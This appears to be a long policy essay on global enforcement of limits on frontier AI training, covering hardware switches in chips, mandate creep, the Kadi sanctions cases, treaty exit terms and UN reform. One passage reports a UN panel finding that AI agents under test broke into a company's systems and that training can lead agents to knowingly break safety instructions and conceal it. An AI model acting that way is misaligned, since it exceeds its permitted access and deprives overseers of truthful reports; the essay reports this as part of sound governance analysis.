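The evidence might also be wrong. Suppose that 2% of suspicious data centres host an illegal run, and that intelligence services correctly flag 90% of those but also flag 5% of the innocent ones. Out of 1,000 sites, they would flag 18 guilty ones and 49 innocent ones, so nearly three in four flagged sites would be innocent. Inspections could resolve most of these cases, but under the two-country version China could veto an inspection too. The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that governments may act on bad intelligence even when inspectors report finding nothing.

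Scher and colleagues reply that states already use sabotage and air strikes against weapons programmes they fear, and that no treaty can stop a government from doing what it thinks its survival requires. They argue that spelling out the conditions for such actions should make them more predictable and harder to abuse, and that if the threat is credible, nobody should have to carry it out. They also argue that even a serious risk of war might be the smaller danger if a superintelligence would kill everyone.

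The last reply depends on how likely the catastrophe is. It is strong at their estimate, but someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand would be reckless to bomb China over it. The argument about abuse is weaker. The Executive Council is supposed to review each Protective Action afterwards, but in the two-country version the United States could veto any finding that its own strike was excessive. The fifteen-seat version is better on this point because a majority could at least condemn the attacker.

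Great powers have usually punished each other by withdrawing their own cooperation. After Russia suspended its participation in New START, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors in June 2023. Both countries said they would still keep to the treaty's limits on warheads, as Wasil and colleagues recount. This kind of response takes little effort, needs no vote and is unlikely to start a war. But if the United States responded to an illegal Chinese AI training run by resuming its own training, it would add to the danger that an AI treaty was meant to prevent.

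Scher and colleagues also mention ways to build the penalty into the hardware. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's large clusters to let either side permanently disable the other's chips. Or the chips that Belfield describes, which stop working without regular permission, could require that permission from several countries. Either method would make punishment fast and much less bloody than an air strike. But China could also use its switch at the start of a war over Taiwan, or a hacker could find it. And a government planning to cheat would try to make its own chips without the switch.

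A third suggestion is to put important data centres in other countries, which could seize them if the owner broke the agreement. The United States and China are unlikely to send their best machines abroad on those terms. They might accept the arrangement for the few training runs that the treaty allowed above the normal limit, because a government that disliked the terms could forgo those runs.

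## Keeping a global enforcement body within its mandate

A global body that controlled switches in every country's AI chips could stop an illegal training run within seconds. It could also switch off a country that had broken no rule but had annoyed the body's leading members. Fear of such abuse leads to an argument against global enforcement in general:

1. To enforce a limit, a body must be able to make any state comply, including the strongest.
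2. A body that can make the strongest state obey one rule can make every state obey any rule.
3. So a body strong enough to enforce limits is strong enough to dominate everyone.
4. So a body too weak to dominate is also too weak to enforce.

The last step only restates the one before it, so the argument depends on the claim that a body able to enforce one rule can enforce any rule. That claim is false of a body with no army, because it relies on states for its power and they provide it only for particular purposes. Countries that export chips might stop deliveries to a government if the body reported an illegal training run there, but they would ignore the body if it told that government to change its laws on religion.

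The argument still has some force, but not equally for all countries. Small countries have more reason to fear domination, because the United States and China, acting together, could use the body against them. The two could bully a small country without the body too, but an official finding would make the bullying look lawful. The body would more often be too weak against the United States or China, because few states would dare to carry out its decisions against either.

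If the chips contained switches, the body would no longer need states to act for it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove what the chip had done or block forbidden work. It suggests ways to spread control of these chips among several states. A chip might keep running as long as any one of several major states signed its licence, so it would be disabled only if all of them refused. This would protect well against abuse, but one friendly state could keep a rule-breaker's chips running.

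A similar trade-off applies to new rules. Suppose five blocs of states vote on each rule, and each bloc independently supports a justified rule 90% of the time and an abusive one 20% of the time.

| Votes needed | Chance that a justified rule passes | Chance that an abusive rule passes |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 99% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 92% | 0.7% |
| All five | 59% | 0.03% |

These figures are invented, and real allies vote together. Aarne and Petrie also expect major states to insist on a veto, because without one the others could write a rule that slowed only one country's chips. But voting rules can be more or less strict. In the table, requiring four votes instead of three prevents most of the abuse and blocks few good rules.

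Having no global body also risks domination. Scher and colleagues argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence might gain unrivalled economic and military power, with little to prevent permanent authoritarian rule. This argument is strong if one shares their view of superintelligence. But their draft would also give governments more power at home. They cite existing American surveillance as a precedent and say that safeguards could probably prevent misuse. That precedent is not reassuring, so preventing misuse would depend heavily on the safeguards.

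### Dufek's world state and the federalist reply

In *Why a World State is Unavoidable in Planetary Defense*, the political theorist Pavel Dufek argues that effective global coercion requires something close to a world state. He is writing about protecting the Earth from asteroids, though he thinks the point arguably applies to other global problems. He takes no position on whether a world state would be desirable, only that people will need one if they want a reliable global defence.

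Dufek argues that defence against extinction has to come before other goals, so some authority must be able to overrule governments that would rather spend the money on something else. This defence needs one body of law that applies to everyone, because powerful states can exploit a patchwork of overlapping rules. It also needs steady funding, which in his view means global taxes and officials who can punish those who don't pay. Because the danger never goes away, the emergency is permanent. He concludes that whoever decides what the emergency requires is sovereign, because their decisions in effect limit what everyone else can do.

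Asteroid defence turned out to be a poor example of a problem that needs a global authority, because in September 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit without one by crashing a spacecraft into it. Controlling AI needs wider cooperation than deflecting asteroids, since one careless country can undo the work of the rest. But it may cost much less, and the IAEA's members already pay for nuclear inspections without a global tax.

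Dufek's point about emergencies is harder to answer. A halt on superintelligence might require a body to hold emergency powers for decades, and a body that did so would be governing. He also cites research on the International Monetary Fund and the UN's staff showing that international organisations tend to become partly independent of the states that founded them.

World federalists accept the need for a world government but would confine it to problems that countries cannot handle alone. More than 50 federalist groups called for such a government at Montreux, Switzerland, in 1947. The political scientist Daniel Deudney rejects even a federal world state. Under his alternative, described in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025), several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use the most destructive weapons. Treaties could apply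 the same idea to AI by requiring both the home government and the global body to approve the riskiest training runs.

Dufek thinks that proposals for a limited authority assume it could do the job when they need to prove it. This criticism is fair, but he does not prove that a limited authority couldn't do the job. The IAEA has a limited remit, and although it has failed in important cases, it has verified a great deal of nuclear material.

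A bigger problem for federalists is that listed powers expand through interpretation. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. In 1942 the Supreme Court ruled that this power covered wheat that Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, grew partly to feed his own animals. The Court reasoned that one farmer's wheat hardly mattered, but many farmers doing the same would affect the national price. That reasoning is sensible, but it lets Congress regulate almost anything.

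### What would make the body legitimate

A global body is legitimate only if it has a right to make its decisions and the people affected have good reason to accept them even when they lose. Obedience is not enough, because a government might obey only because it fears losing its supply of chips. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) collects tests of legitimacy from political theory. The paper uses them to assess rule by a superintelligent AI, but most of the theories concern human institutions, and four of their requirements matter most here.

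Formal consent is the easiest to arrange, because a treaty binds only the states that sign it. But a country that had to sign to get advanced chips has not consented very freely, and a dictator's signature is weak evidence of what the population wants.

Fair representation is harder to achieve. The two-country version of the MIRI draft would deny it to nearly every government. Giving every country one vote would also be unfair, since Barbados would count as much as India. Requiring separate majorities among the leading AI countries and among the rest would again be a reasonable compromise.

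The philosopher John Rawls held that political power needs a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or way of life. Preventing an engineered pandemic easily passes this test. A technical threshold can also pass if the body publishes its evidence. Expertise alone is not enough to justify the body's power. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer that someone who knows better has a right to be in charge.

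The last demand is protection from arbitrary power. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. By this standard, a body that could switch off a country's hospitals without answering to anyone would already dominate that country, however good its intentions. The country would need a way to challenge the decision with a real chance of winning.

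### How a sanctions list outgrew Afghanistan

Mandate creep is the gradual spread of an organisation's activity beyond its original tasks. Ambitious officials can cause it, and so can member states, when they give a new problem to an organisation that already has the tools to handle it. The Security Council's terrorist sanctions list grew because member states applied it to new problems.

The Court of First Instance's *Kadi v Council and Commission* (2005) recounts that the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1267 in October 1999, condemning the use of Afghan territory to shelter and train terrorists. The resolution ordered states to freeze the funds of the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, until the group surrendered Osama bin Laden. In December 2000 the Security Council extended the freeze to bin Laden and his associates for twelve months. In January 2002, after the Taliban had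 lost power, it removed the link to Afghanistan and the end date. It promised to review the measures after a year, but only to decide whether to continue or "improve" them.

The Council added Islamic State to the sanctions list in 2015, and the list is still in use. The committee amended 21 entries on 18 August 2026, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 21 Entries* (2026). Everyone on the list is subject to an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo.

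The Council voted for each extension and had good reason to, since Al-Qaida did operate far beyond Afghanistan. But a way to pressure one regime became a permanent worldwide system for freezing people's property without a court conviction. A list of powers would not have prevented this, because the Council was entitled to take every step.

### The Kadi rulings

In late 2001 the UN Security Council's sanctions committee added Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and Al Barakaat, a foundation based in Sweden, to its sanctions list. The European Union then froze their funds, as the UN required of its members. Kadi and Al Barakaat, who had not been shown the evidence against them, sued. In 2005 the Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, upheld the freeze. It reasoned that the UN Charter prevails over European law, so European judges generally could not review a measure that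 carried out the Security Council's orders.

The EU's highest court reversed this in September 2008. The judges reviewed the EU's own regulation, not the UN resolution (European Court of Justice, *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation Freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat's Funds*, 2008). According to Tridimas's *Terrorism and the ECJ* (2009), UN Security Council resolutions bind in international law but cannot override Europe's internal standards on fundamental rights.

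The court accepted that a freeze has to come as a surprise, so the authorities did not have to warn Kadi or hear him first. But they should have given him their reasons as soon as possible afterwards, and they never did. This violated his rights to defend himself and to have a court review the case, and made the freeze an unjustified restriction of his property. The judges left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure, because he might otherwise have moved the money and the accusations might still have been true.

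The EU sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and kept his funds frozen. He sued again and won in the lower court in 2010. The UN removed him from its list in October 2012, after his funds had been frozen for about eleven years. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2013) rejected the EU's final appeal because the authorities had produced no evidence to support the accusations.

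The UN also changed its procedure in December 2009, when the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. The Council later praised the office for helping to ensure "fair and clear procedures", according to UN News' *Security Council stresses need for due process in Al-Qaida sanctions regime* (2011). Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee votes to keep it or a member refers the case to the full Council. Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, counts 102 completed cases, of which 71 led to removal. Many listings therefore failed an independent review, but it doesn't follow that 70% of all listings were wrong, because people with good cases were more likely to apply and some had probably changed since they joined the list.

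The reform is real but incomplete. The Charity & Security Network cites a UN human rights expert who objected in 2012 that the Ombudsperson could not make the final decision or force governments to provide information. In the two cases completed in the six months before Malanjum reported, seven states did not reply. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2023) also complained that the UN classified the Ombudsperson as a consultant managed by one of its departments. The office covers only this one sanctions list.

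Kadi had a remedy because the UN relied on states to freeze his money, and the European states answered to independent courts. An AI treaty carried out by national governments would allow the same protection. But it would also weaken enforcement, because a government that wanted to escape a limit on training could have an obedient court declare the limit unconstitutional. The treaty should therefore let national courts protect the rights of particular people and companies, but leave disputes over the limit itself to an international court.

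### Seven safeguards

| Safeguard | Failure it should prevent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Listed powers | The body takes on new tasks without permission. | People can read a list broadly. |
| Separate court | Officials decide how far their own powers go. | States can block the appointment of judges, and judges may favour expansion. |
| Split control of inspection and punishment | One office accuses, judges and punishes. | Every handover is a chance to stall. |
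| Member-controlled budget | The body grows without its members' agreement. | Large contributors can starve it of money. |
| Right of appeal | An innocent company or person loses property on secret evidence. | Appeals can delay urgent action. |
| Expiry dates | Temporary powers become permanent. | Developers can wait for a limit to lapse. |
| Lawful exit | A bad rule traps the countries that accepted it. | A country can leave just when restraint matters most. |

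A separate court may restrain the body less than expected. Dufek describes the EU's court as the main force behind European unification. To keep the court from expanding the body's powers in a similar way, the treaty could state that the body has only the powers the text clearly gives it. Judges should also stay in office until their successors arrive, so that no government can close the court by refusing to appoint anyone.

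Members should not let the body raise its own revenue. If it charged a fee for every chip it licensed, it would have a reason to require licences for more kinds of chip. Members could approve its budget for several years at a time, so that a large contributor could not cut off its funding during an investigation. The court and the appeals office would need their own funding, or they might end up in the same position as the Ombudsperson.

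Appeals need not delay action in an emergency. The European judges in Kadi's case accepted that authorities can act first and explain soon afterwards. If the body paused a run on 2,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, the delay would cost about $96,000 a day in rent, and the body could compensate a company that won its appeal. With 100,000 chips the cost would be $4.8 million a day, which would give the body a good reason to hear appeals quickly.

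### When a limit should end

Expiry dates and exit clauses let governments escape good rules as well as bad ones. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares ways to end or relax a cap on AI training. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed the agreement, and that some countries with weaker AI industries have not.

A treaty is hardest to leave when it has no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member can then generally leave only if all the others agree, the drafters meant to allow it, or the treaty's nature implies it. This stops a government from abandoning a limit as soon as it sees an advantage in doing so, but it also makes mistakes hard to correct. If researchers made large training runs safe, one government that benefited from the limit on them could still keep it in force for everyone. Finke adds that a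 government with too little freedom becomes more likely to break the agreement. It would then have a reason to do so secretly, which is worse for the others than an open departure.

A treaty restrains its members less if they can leave easily. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences, let either side leave if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests. Each government judged that for itself, and the United States left in 2002 to build defences that the treaty prohibited. A country can also demand looser limits by threatening to leave.

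A simple model by Aarne and Petrie helps show when a country would leave. They built it for secret cheating, but it applies to exit as well. Let staying in the agreement be worth 1 and winning an AI race be worth V. Losing the race, or a catastrophe that harms both sides, is worth nothing. If c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w is the leaver's chance of winning otherwise, the country stays when

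V × (1 − c) × w < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as staying and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the country leaves only if its chance of winning is above 74%. If winning is worth twice as much, the threshold falls to 56%. A long notice period helps because rivals can use the time to prepare, which keeps the leaver's chance of winning closer to 50%. But the government most in need of restraint, one that thinks a race is perfectly safe, would leave more readily, with thresholds of 67% and 50% in the same two cases.

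Finke recommends a five-year term for the treaty, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If governments could not agree on them in time, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases that period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, about four months, so that members could stay ahead if an outsider suddenly started building one. Without such outsiders, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

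Four months is enough to respond to a newcomer but seems too short to deal with a member that leaves. The United States or China would already have its data centres, and the other members would have only those four months to persuade it to stay or prepare for a race. The MIRI draft's twelve months, with the surrender of large chip clusters, is safer if the departing country would comply. A fixed term has a similar problem. Finke points out that developers who expect a limit to lapse can spend the years before then preparing to speed up, and that companies can concentrate their lobbying on the renewal.

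What happens if governments cannot agree matters as much as the date. The 2002 review of the terrorist list offered no way to end it. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted no limits could refuse every proposal and hope that the treaty ended. In one of Aarne and Petrie's designs, the rules in each chip would expire after, say, three months, and the chip would lock unless states approved an update. One state could then threaten to block the update and lock everyone's chips, so Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the old rules.

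The limit on training and the body's intrusive powers should probably end under different rules. The limit would continue until a large majority voted to relax or end it, with no country holding a veto. Intrusive powers, such as searching private offices or restricting research, would lapse after two or three years unless the same majority renewed them. A deadlock would then leave the limit, which is the main protection, in place while the intrusive powers lapsed. The great powers might reject any plan without a veto, in which case the treaty would need a fixed term, despite its faults.

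### Two requests for more power

Suppose that five years after the treaty begins, the global body asks to monitor personal computers, and has a good reason. A home computer with a chip a quarter as fast as an H100 would need about 128 years to carry out 10²⁴ FLOP. But after five years of more efficient methods, at the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues use, the same computer could achieve the same result in about six months, if it had enough memory. One home computer would still be a minor concern, but a very large number of them might be a bigger one, as with Filburn's wheat.

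If the treaty lists only large clusters and data centres, the enforcement body may not monitor personal computers unless its members agree to amend the treaty. They should be slow to agree. Suppose 100 people among a billion computer owners are training banned models. Software that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would report 90 guilty people and about a million innocent ones. The body would also be reading people's private work in countries where people can be imprisoned for their opinions.

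Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer chips and put enforcement features only in specialised AI chips. They argue that owners of large data centres will keep their lead and can use it to develop defences. This is plausible for cyberattacks but less so for pathogens, where an attack may be much easier than a defence. They admit that small amounts of computing power might prove dangerous, but by then so many ordinary chips would exist that controls on new ones would have little effect.

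National police and courts would have to deal with most of that danger, and the global body could check that every country had suitable laws. If one home computer could help kill millions of people, governments might need the kind of policing that Bostrom describes. They should have to decide that openly, because an inspectorate should not gain such a power by reinterpreting the word "cluster".

Suppose AI-written stories have convinced millions of people that the enforcement body's inspectors are foreign spies, and one government is about to leave the treaty as a result. The body asks to police political disinformation by ordering the removal of false stories and stopping AI chips from running models that produce them.

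Members should refuse this request however well the software works. Aarne and Petrie note that people disagree deeply, within and between countries, about what counts as misinformation, and that misinformation is not clearly a matter of international security. A government accused of hiding a training run could call the accusation disinformation, and a president losing an election could say the same about criticism. Technical expertise would not let the body settle such disputes in a way that the losing side could reasonably accept.

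The treaty should explicitly deny the body any power to censor, because chips that can block a dangerous training run could also block a model that criticised a government. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips should always allow some small-scale computing, whatever later rules say, so that nobody could censor small models everywhere. They compare this protection to a bill of rights, though they think it would be technically very difficult at first. The body could still answer claims that its inspectors are spies by publishing their names, nationalities and findings, and national courts could deal with anyone who forged its documents.

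## Reforms to the United Nations, its agencies and national law

States could create a global body for AI without amending the UN Charter. They would need to amend it only for more ambitious reforms, such as abolishing the veto, making the General Assembly's resolutions binding or letting the UN levy its own taxes.

### Amending the Charter

The United Nations' *Chapter XVIII* sets out two procedures for amending the UN Charter. Under the first, in Article 108, two-thirds of the General Assembly's members must adopt an amendment, and two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must then ratify it through their own constitutional processes. The UN has 193 members, so an amendment needs 129 votes and then 129 ratifications. Any 65 countries can block it by failing to ratify, and so can any one of the permanent five. In the United States, ratification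 normally needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could block an amendment.

Article 109 provides for a conference to review the whole Charter. Two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine of the Security Council's fifteen members can together call one, so no permanent member can veto it. Each country has one vote at the conference, which can recommend changes by a two-thirds majority. But these changes need the same 129 ratifications, including those of all five permanent members, so a conference could embarrass a permanent member that objected but not overrule it. Under the Charter, a conference was easier to call at the Assembly's tenth session, in 1955. Governments agreed that year to hold one at an appropriate time, but have never done so.

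The UN's members have amended the Charter on three occasions, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*.

| Adopted | In force | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 1963 | August 1965 | The Security Council grew from 11 members to 15, and its decisions now needed nine votes instead of seven. The Economic and Social Council grew from 18 to 27. |
| December 1965 | June 1968 | Calling a review conference now needed nine Security Council votes instead of seven. |
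| December 1971 | September 1973 | The Economic and Social Council grew from 27 members to 54. |

All three changed the size of a council or the number of votes it needed, and none changed the veto. The 1963 amendments offer some encouragement. Only one permanent member voted to enlarge the Security Council, and France and the Soviet Union voted against, yet all five had ratified within 21 months. Dozens of newly independent countries wanted seats, and opposing them had probably become politically damaging. But adding seats is much easier for permanent members to accept than losing a veto.

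Governments can make smaller changes without amending the UN Charter. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after every veto, which puts some pressure on the country that cast it to explain itself. The five permanent members could also promise not to use the veto in certain cases. France has proposed this for mass atrocities, but the United States, Russia and China have not agreed, and such a promise would not be legally binding.

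### Four ways to create a new body

| Route | Legal force | Likely speed | Exposure to the veto | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary organ of the General Assembly | Cannot bind states | One to two years | None | The UN's scientific panel on AI, 2025 |
| Security Council resolution | Can bind every UN member under Chapter VII | Weeks or months, if the permanent members agree | Complete | Weapons inspectors for Iraq, 1991 |
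| Wider mandate for an existing agency | Depends on the agency's treaty | A year or two within existing powers, possibly decades if the treaty has to change | None | Aviation security audits, 2002 |
| Separate treaty, linked to the UN by agreement | Binds the countries that join | Usually four years or more | None, unless the treaty makes a great power's ratification a condition | The IAEA, 1957 |

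An organ of the General Assembly is the easiest of these to set up. Governments agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI, set its terms in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. An organ created this way could inspect a data centre only if the host government invited it.

The Security Council can act much faster than countries can negotiate a treaty, and it can bind countries that object. In April 1991 it ordered Iraq to accept weapons inspectors, and the first teams were at work within about two months. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so the Council could create a body for AI only if both wanted one, in which case they could sign a treaty instead. A resolution would be more useful later, to extend the treaty's rules to countries that had refused to join.

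Giving an existing agency a new task works well when the task resembles its old ones. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the members of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, agreed to compulsory audits of airport security, and the first took place in late 2002. The agency already audited aviation safety, so it had the staff, the methods and the trust of governments. Changing an agency's founding treaty takes far longer. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved a modest enlargement of its board, but more than 25 years later too few had ratified the change for it to take effect. The IAEA's statute covers atomic energy, so making the agency responsible for data centres would probably require another amendment.

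Some people suggest the International Telecommunication Union instead. Rhodes and Kemp (2024) report legal arguments that the union's mandate already covers many AI systems (*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*). They think governments are unlikely to accept this interpretation, since governments have resisted the union's attempts to take a larger role in running the internet.

A separate treaty takes longest but can give a body real powers over the countries that join. How long it takes depends on which countries have to join. The IAEA opened less than four years after Eisenhower proposed it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came into force in 2021, about four years after the General Assembly decided to negotiate it, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. The drafters of the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests wanted to bind every country that mattered,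 so they required 44 named countries to ratify it before it could take effect. Any one of the 44 can therefore block the treaty, and it is still not in force because several have not ratified it.

An AI treaty would face the same choice. It could reasonably require ratification by the United States and China, because the limits would mean little without them, but by few other countries. Governments can also start work before the treaty is ratified. The preparatory commission for the test-ban treaty has built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which has detected North Korea's nuclear tests. A similar commission for AI could begin a chip register and train inspectors.

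The new body would then sign an agreement with the UN. The most important clause would let it report breaches directly to the Security Council, as the IAEA can. The body could also join the UN's pension fund and use its travel documents, which would save a small organisation a lot of work.

### What the UN's panel and dialogue do

The UN has two permanent bodies devoted to AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) restricts both to non-military AI.

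The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. They must produce one report a year that summarises existing research, along with shorter briefs when they see a need. Their reports are meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. In March 2026 the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

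The Dialogue is an annual meeting for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. It lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. The co-chairs publish a summary, and at the 2027 meeting they must also consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The Assembly may then reconsider the terms of both bodies during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027.

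The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States objected that the selection had not been transparent and said it would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, the Philippines' Inquirer reported. But the United Nations' *FAQ* says that the Panel will not set rules or enforce standards, and that the Dialogue does not regulate either. If the United States objects even to a panel that summarises research, persuading it to accept inspectors will be much harder.

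The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The report covered seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. In it, the Panel warned that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Another report followed in November.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is closer to what an enforcer would need. Published in September, it examines how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It identifies three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The Panel found that all three had come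 together outside a laboratory. It also found that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and hide that they have done so. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

The Dialogue has produced less. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the Dialogue's first meeting, on 6 and 7 July, Guterres announced a pledge on child safety, a capacity-building network and an initiative on AI's environmental effects. His successor will have to decide how much effort to put into them.

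Neither body has much money of its own. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and invited donations. Their staff come from the UN's digital office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The Panel has named Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors but, as Tech Policy Press points out, has not disclosed how much they gave or on what conditions. In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a reporter asked how an organisation without money could pay for the Panel, and Guterres replied that he was sure there would be many ways to find funding.

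The Panel performs part of one of the eight functions of AI control, assessing risk. The Dialogue helps with setting rules, but only by discussing them, and supports benefit-sharing through its work on capacity. Neither body licenses, inspects, judges, punishes or responds to emergencies.

### How the panel could support an enforcer

The Panel could help keep a limit on training up to date without any new powers. If a treaty lowered its threshold automatically as training methods improved, someone independent would have to estimate the improvement each year. The Panel could publish that estimate as a scientific finding, and the treaty's formula would turn it into a new limit. The Panel would not prescribe anything, although governments and companies would certainly lobby it about the estimate.

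Other changes would need a new resolution. The Panel cannot make a company hand over its logs after an accident, so its account of an incident depends on what others choose to share. Governments could agree to give it incident reports and safety tests in confidence, but it would then need much stricter conflict-of-interest rules. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and they should not see their competitors' secrets. The resolution would also have to remove, or at least loosen, the restriction to non-military AI, because a laboratory can move the same model between civilian and military uses.

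The AI panel should not judge breaches. Its science is useful partly because an adverse finding has no automatic consequences for a country. If findings could lead to sanctions, governments would fight over every appointment and every sentence. This already happens to some extent at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summaries and a cycle of reports takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year without needing anyone's approval. That is probably the right choice for such a fast-moving subject, although governments find it harder to disown findings they have approved.

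Guterres wants the two bodies to do more than they now can. On 24 November he told the Security Council that they should help countries agree on common baselines for frontier AI, common methods to verify risks and, eventually, a framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Dialogue could begin those discussions, but it meets for only two days a year and includes companies and campaigners, so governments could not use it to negotiate an inspection regime. They would need a separate conference with a mandate to write a treaty.

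### One central agency or several specialised ones

Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argues that the UN should update its existing institutions instead of creating a global AI agency. He wrote before the Panel existed, at a time when Guterres, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak and Sam Altman were all calling for new international bodies, with different ideas of what they should do. The argument has three main parts:

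1. AI causes different problems in different fields. Autonomous weapons are a matter for arms control, facial recognition for human rights, and poor countries' lack of computing power for development. Each needs different experts and different rules.
2. Governments disagree even about narrow questions, so they would disagree more inside an agency with a vague mandate. In late 2023 a mild, non-binding UN resolution on autonomous weapons drew five votes against, including India's and Russia's, and eight abstentions, including China's.
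3. The IAEA is a poor model, because companies and universities develop much of AI and experts cannot agree on its long-term risks.

Nabil proposes that working groups identify the fields where the UN has an advantage, and that existing agencies develop voluntary frameworks and technical standards in those fields. They would start with civilian uses, where governments are less divided. He accepts that some problems may eventually need new institutions.

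This argument is convincing against an agency for "AI" in general, but much weaker against a body that only checks limits on large training runs, because that body would have the specific mandate he finds missing. A voluntary framework would also do nothing to stop the one careless country that a limit is meant to stop.

The UN's own agencies reached a similar conclusion in the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024). More than 40 UN entities contributed to it, and it recommends that they continue to coordinate through a "networked approach". They have a great deal of relevant experience, including with audits of airlines, ships and nuclear sites, but they also have an interest in avoiding a central agency, which might take over their work. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke draws on his experience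 as a negotiator to describe UN entities fighting over mandates on AI, and lobbying governments for them, as donations shrink.

A network can also leave gaps that no member has to fill. In a 2019 survey, Rhodes and Kemp found many organisations working on some aspect of AI but no international law that directly governed the development of highly capable systems. At the time, no central body had the power to foresee global catastrophes, which the UN's panel now partly does, or to coordinate the response to them.

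Natorski finds that states keep the decisive role both when existing organisations take up AI and when governments create new forums for it. Centralising control in one agency would therefore not, by itself, enable that agency to force a reluctant government to act.

Computers should be regulated separately from their uses. The same chips can train a medical model one week and a hacking tool the next, so one body should inspect data centres, rather than separate health, telecommunications and arms-control agencies. Existing agencies should oversee what people do with finished models, which doesn't require knowing how many chips a company owns. For example, the World Health Organization understands diagnostic software, and the International Civil Aviation Organization understands autopilots.

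### Whether AI and pathogens should share a body

AI and engineered pathogens both pass most of the tests for a global authority, so a single body for both has some appeal. Members would need to negotiate only one set of rules on voting, appeals and exit. One organisation could also monitor risks that involve both technologies, such as an AI model that helps someone design a virus and order its DNA.

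AI and biological inspectors do very different work. An AI inspector counts chips, measures electricity and examines records of computation. A biological inspector checks freezers, fermenters, air filters and staff vaccination records, and has far more sites to cover, most of them ordinary hospitals, universities and drug companies. Few people could do both jobs. A shared body would also allow a political dispute in one field to disrupt inspections in the other. If China expelled the inspectors over a disputed training run, inspections of Chinese biological laboratories might end too.

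History offers slightly more support for controlling dangerous technologies together. Governments at first dealt with chemical and biological weapons jointly, and a 1925 treaty banned the use of both in war. Around 1970 they separated the two because a biological ban looked easier to agree. They had that ban by 1972, more than twenty years before the chemical treaty was ready, but it had no inspectors. According to Rhodes and Kemp, the chemical weapons organisation has about 500 staff and €70 million a year, while the biological convention has three staff. If governments had kept the subjects together, the biological ban might have included inspectors, or both treaties might have failed.

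Two inspectorates with a shared court and appeals office would probably work best. A small joint team could handle AI models with dangerous biological abilities.

The WHO should not run the biological inspectorate, although it is the obvious candidate. Countries report outbreaks to the WHO partly because it sends help. If a report could lead to an accusation and then to sanctions, some governments would keep quiet, and a few days' delay could let an epidemic spread. The WHO's members are also wary of giving it more power. The pandemic agreement they adopted in May 2025 expressly denies its staff any authority to dictate national laws or order measures such as lockdowns. The United States left the organisation in January 2026.

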